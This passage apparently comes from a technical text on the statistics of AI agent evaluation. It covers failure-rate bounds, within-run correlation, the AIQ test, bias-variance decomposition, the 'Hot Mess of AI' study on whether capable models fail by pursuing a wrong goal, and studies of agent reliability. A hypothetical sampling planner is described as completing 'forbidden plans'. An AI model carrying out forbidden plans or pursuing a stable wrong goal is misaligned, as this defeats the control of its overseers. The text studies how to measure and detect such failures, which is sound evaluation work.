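As with rollouts, $n$ independent runs contain no failure with probability $(1-p)^n$ if the agent fails in a proportion $p$ of its runs. A tester who has seen $n$ clean runs can ask which failure rate would make such a record a 5% coincidence. Solving for $p$ gives the upper bound

$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The bound is about 14% after 20 clean runs, 5% after 60 and 1% after 300. A tester who starts out considering every failure rate equally likely would get nearly the same figures from Bayes' rule, such as 13% after 20 clean runs.

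A bound of 1% still allows for about ten failures in 1,000 uses. A single failure in 60 runs raises the bound to 7.7%, from 4.9% with no failures.

The bound applies only under the tested conditions, including the simulation budget, because an agent with a larger budget may find forbidden plans that a smaller search missed.

### Steps within a run

One run of 1,000 steps is less informative than 1,000 runs, because the steps of a run share a starting point, and often a map, a random seed and whatever the agent has stored. The corridor agent that uses the same ten random sequences for every decision is an extreme case, because it either always sets out or never does. A run of 1,000 decisions shows which kind a particular agent is, but gives no more information than a single decision about how common each kind is.

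If any two steps of the same run have correlation $\rho$, then $k$ runs of $m$ steps each contain about as much information about the average as

$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent steps. With $\rho=0.1$, one run of 1,000 steps is worth about ten independent observations, while 100 runs of ten steps are worth about 526. The ordinary corridor agent is an exception because it keeps nothing between decisions. Each return to the start is a fresh attempt, so a long run is as good as many short ones, provided the observer doesn't mix decisions made at different positions.

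Everything an agent built on a language model has written so far influences what it writes next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus recorded 60,000 runs of such agents on programming tasks for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). In one example, two runs of the same model began with the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). The first run then planned to search for a specific piece of code, while the second planned to check the source code. The first looked in a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Many of the failed run's later steps followed from that one early difference, so counting them as separate mistakes would exaggerate the evidence against the agent.

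Many short runs can miss anything slow or late. A three-step run can't show whether an agent reaches the end of a six-step corridor. A thousand clean runs of 50 steps put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate over those 50 steps, but provide no evidence about step 51. If the risk of failure were the same at every step and independent of the past, only the total number of steps would matter. A tester who doesn't know whether the risk is constant and independent needs some long runs as well.

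### One run in each of many environments

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test that never repeats a run deliberately. They wanted a practical version of the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence. Nobody can compute its weighted average over all computable environments, so they estimate it from a random sample:

1. Write a random program, symbol by symbol, until an end marker comes up. Short programs come up more often, which gives simple environments more weight automatically.
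2. Discard the program if it takes too long to run, or if it never reads the agent's actions or never produces output.
3. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of cycles. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's action and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100.
4. Repeat with new programs and average the results.

Legg and Veness call the result the algorithmic intelligence quotient, or AIQ. They write the programs in an extended version of BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. They also run each program with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average. To compare two agents, they can test both on the same programs, which applies the method of common random numbers to whole environments.

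Legg and Veness tested a simple agent that tracks only the average reward of each action, several agents that learn action values by trial and error, and MC-AIXI, the approximation of AIXI by Veness and colleagues. Most agents were run on 10,000 programs per test, but MC-AIXI needed too much computation for that many. It came first when runs lasted 100,000 cycles. In shorter runs it ranked lower, while the other agents kept their order. They think its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Their first attempts to make it score as well in shorter runs failed. A tester who used only short runs would therefore have underrated MC-AIXI.

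In runs of 50,000 cycles, MC-AIXI's score rose consistently with the number of simulations it ran before each action. Giving it more memory for its predictions seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point, but the error bars were too wide to be sure.

Running each environment once is a good way to estimate an average. If scores vary between environments with variance $\sigma_B^2$ and between repeated runs of the same environment with variance $\sigma_W^2$, the average over $E$ environments with $R$ runs each has variance

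$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{E}+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{ER}$$

For a fixed total of $ER$ runs, the standard error of the average is smallest when $R=1$. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, for an agent based on one of Anthropic's Sonnet models and scored from 0 to 1. At these values, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points for 100 tasks run once each and 8.7 points for 20 tasks run five times each. But a tester who runs each task once can't tell whether the agent would do the same thing again.

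An AIQ score also depends on the programming language that defines the environments. Legg and Veness tried several small changes to their language and got similar rankings, but they acknowledge that results from one language are little evidence and that others need testing.

### Systematic and variable error

If an agent starts several times from the same state, an observer can split its error into a part that is the same every time and a part that changes. Let $y$ be the outcome of a run, $t$ the outcome that someone wanted, and $\bar y$ the average outcome over many runs. Then

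$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-t)^2\big]}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{(\bar y-t)^2}_{\text{systematic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\bar y)^2\big]}_{\text{variable}}$$

Statisticians call the two parts squared bias and variance. An exhaustive planner with the wrong goal has only systematic error. For the corridor agent, let $y$ be 1 if it sets out and 0 if it collects, and let the wanted outcome be 1:

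| Candidates | Error | Systematic part | Variable part | Variable share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 15% |
| 44 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 79% |
| 200 | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.041 | 96% |

With ten candidates, most of the error counts as systematic, even though the agent has the right goal and the right model and fails only through bad luck in its sampling. A large systematic share therefore doesn't establish that the agent has a different goal. The variable share rises as the agent improves, so a large one doesn't establish that it plans badly. For any task with only success and failure, the variable share equals the success rate $p$, because the variance $p(1-p)$ divided by the error rate $1-p$ is $p$.

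A tester needs a fair number of runs to separate the variable part from the systematic part. Calculating the variable part as the average squared distance from the observed mean makes it too small by a fraction $1/R$ on average, where $R$ is the number of runs, and makes the systematic part too large by the same absolute amount. The variable part is 20% too small on average with five runs and 3% too small with 30.

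### The Hot Mess of AI

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this split to language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether the failures of very capable systems will look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a "hot mess" of actions that serve no goal. Their main measure, error incoherence, is the variable part of the error divided by the total error, with each summed over all questions before dividing.

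The research, done in the summer of 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed software bugs, and responded to questions about matters such as being switched off. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers used ten sets of worked examples, with three attempts per set, so the variable part includes the effect of changing the examples as well as the randomness of the model's answers. For software, they recorded which automated tests each of 30 attempts passed. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version of the split based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, and other versions gave similar results.

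Across the models and tasks, error incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the results on the hardest questions were quite noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger models came closer to the lowest point, but systematic error fell faster with size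 than variable error did.

Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, the variable part fell in proportion to $1/E$ for groups of $E$ answers, while the systematic part stayed the same. A planner that averages its rollouts benefits in the same way. The researchers note that an agent acting in the world usually can't average its actions, because it can't return to the same state and try again.

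They conclude that advanced systems will probably fail on complex tasks in inconsistent ways that do not correspond to any stable goal. Sampling planners are a counterexample, because they can fail inconsistently while pursuing a stable goal. The agent that draws 1,000 candidates has the same objective throughout, but it completes a forbidden plan on about half its attempts, and nearly half of its error counts as variable.

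### Objections to the study

The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, objects first to the definition of incoherence. Under that definition, a model with a tiny systematic error and a small but larger variable error would count as highly incoherent even if it almost never failed, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The measure can also mislead because it can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model always fails one task and passes another half the time. Its error incoherence is 17%. A better model that always passes the first task and still passes the second half the time has an error incoherence of 50%, although it fails less often and varies no more.

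RobertM also argues that the results on model size are mixed and tend to contradict the paper's emphasis. In most experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. The systematic error of the small models that imitated an algorithm came from a lack of ability, and he thinks it implies nothing about systems that can do what people want but are inclined to do something else. The corridor agent with ten candidates supports this distinction, since its systematic error also comes entirely from limited ability.

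One of the paper's authors replied that some of these points were right, agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligent systems, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for what they had measured. The abstract on the ICLR site still uses "incoherence", while later versions of the paper use "error incoherence". In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent, and call the dominance of variable error on long tasks their most robust finding. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, defends the general approach. He expects measured trends in the parts of the error to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

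A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, questions the comparison of long and short attempts at the same question. A long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. If so, the questions themselves would make longer attempts vary more, whichever model answered them. The correlation between length and variable error still holds, but the experiment doesn't establish that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent.

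### Repeated runs of AI agents

Developers usually test an AI agent by running it once on each task and reporting the share of tasks it completes. To find out how far such scores can be trusted, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three language models on 500 programming tasks, pairing each model with two programs that gave it tools. They ran each setting ten times. The gap between the best and worst of ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings.

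An agent's total score can vary little between runs even when its results on individual tasks change a lot. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard for it, the standard deviation of its total score would have been about 2.1 points. It was 1.5, because the agent solves some tasks nearly always and others almost never.

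A tester comparing two agents faces the same problem as a planner comparing two options. Single-run scores in this study typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester needs nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. A one-point difference takes 36 runs of each agent. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed, as it does for rollouts.

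*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found that its Sonnet agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five. Recorded passes tended to score lower when repeated, and recorded failures tended to score higher. This is related to the optimizer's curse, because a group of passes chosen by their results includes some lucky ones.

With very few runs, chance can look like a pattern. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, gave several models three runs at an expense claim. One model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A different model scored 0.10 all three times, which the paper takes as a sign of a fixed flaw rather than chance. But an agent that does well in 20% of runs has a 51% chance of doing badly three times in a row. At 95% confidence, three bad runs rule out only success rates above 63%.

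Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task on two sets of tasks. They measured an agent's consistency on each task as $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is its observed success rate, and averaged this over tasks. The measure is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low for all models, and overall reliability had improved only slightly in two years, while accuracy had risen much more. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

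Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more. Another possible reason is that an agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score under the formula. By the same formula, the corridor agent's consistency at the start is 0.50 with ten candidates, 0 with 44 and 0.84 with 200. Scores based on only five runs are also somewhat too high. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time in the long run scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

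### Variation without sampled planning

None of these results shows that the agents plan by sampling. A language model normally writes by drawing each token at random from a list of probabilities, so its runs differ even if it never compares imagined futures. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at the usual settings. Runs still diverged early, though later than at those settings. For one agent, the first difference typically came at the 56th token instead of the fifth.

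The hardware explains part of this. Computers round the results of calculations, so doing the same sum in a different order can change the last digits and occasionally the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that rounding alone doesn't explain the variation, since repeating a multiplication on the same data on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result. According to the post, as Willison (2025) quotes it, the main cause is that the number of requests a server handles together changes with demand. An agent may therefore act differently depending on how many other people are using the same server.

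The tasks can add variation too. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates three possible sources of unreliable results: randomness in the model and its surroundings, unclear instructions, and differences in the agent's strategy. Only the last involves planning, and even a change of strategy may start with a single different token.

Identical runs don't prove that an agent plans exhaustively, because a sampling planner with a fixed random seed in a deterministic environment repeats the same mistake every time. To find out whether sampling is responsible, a tester has to change the seed or the simulation budget, keep everything else the same, and do enough runs to detect a difference.
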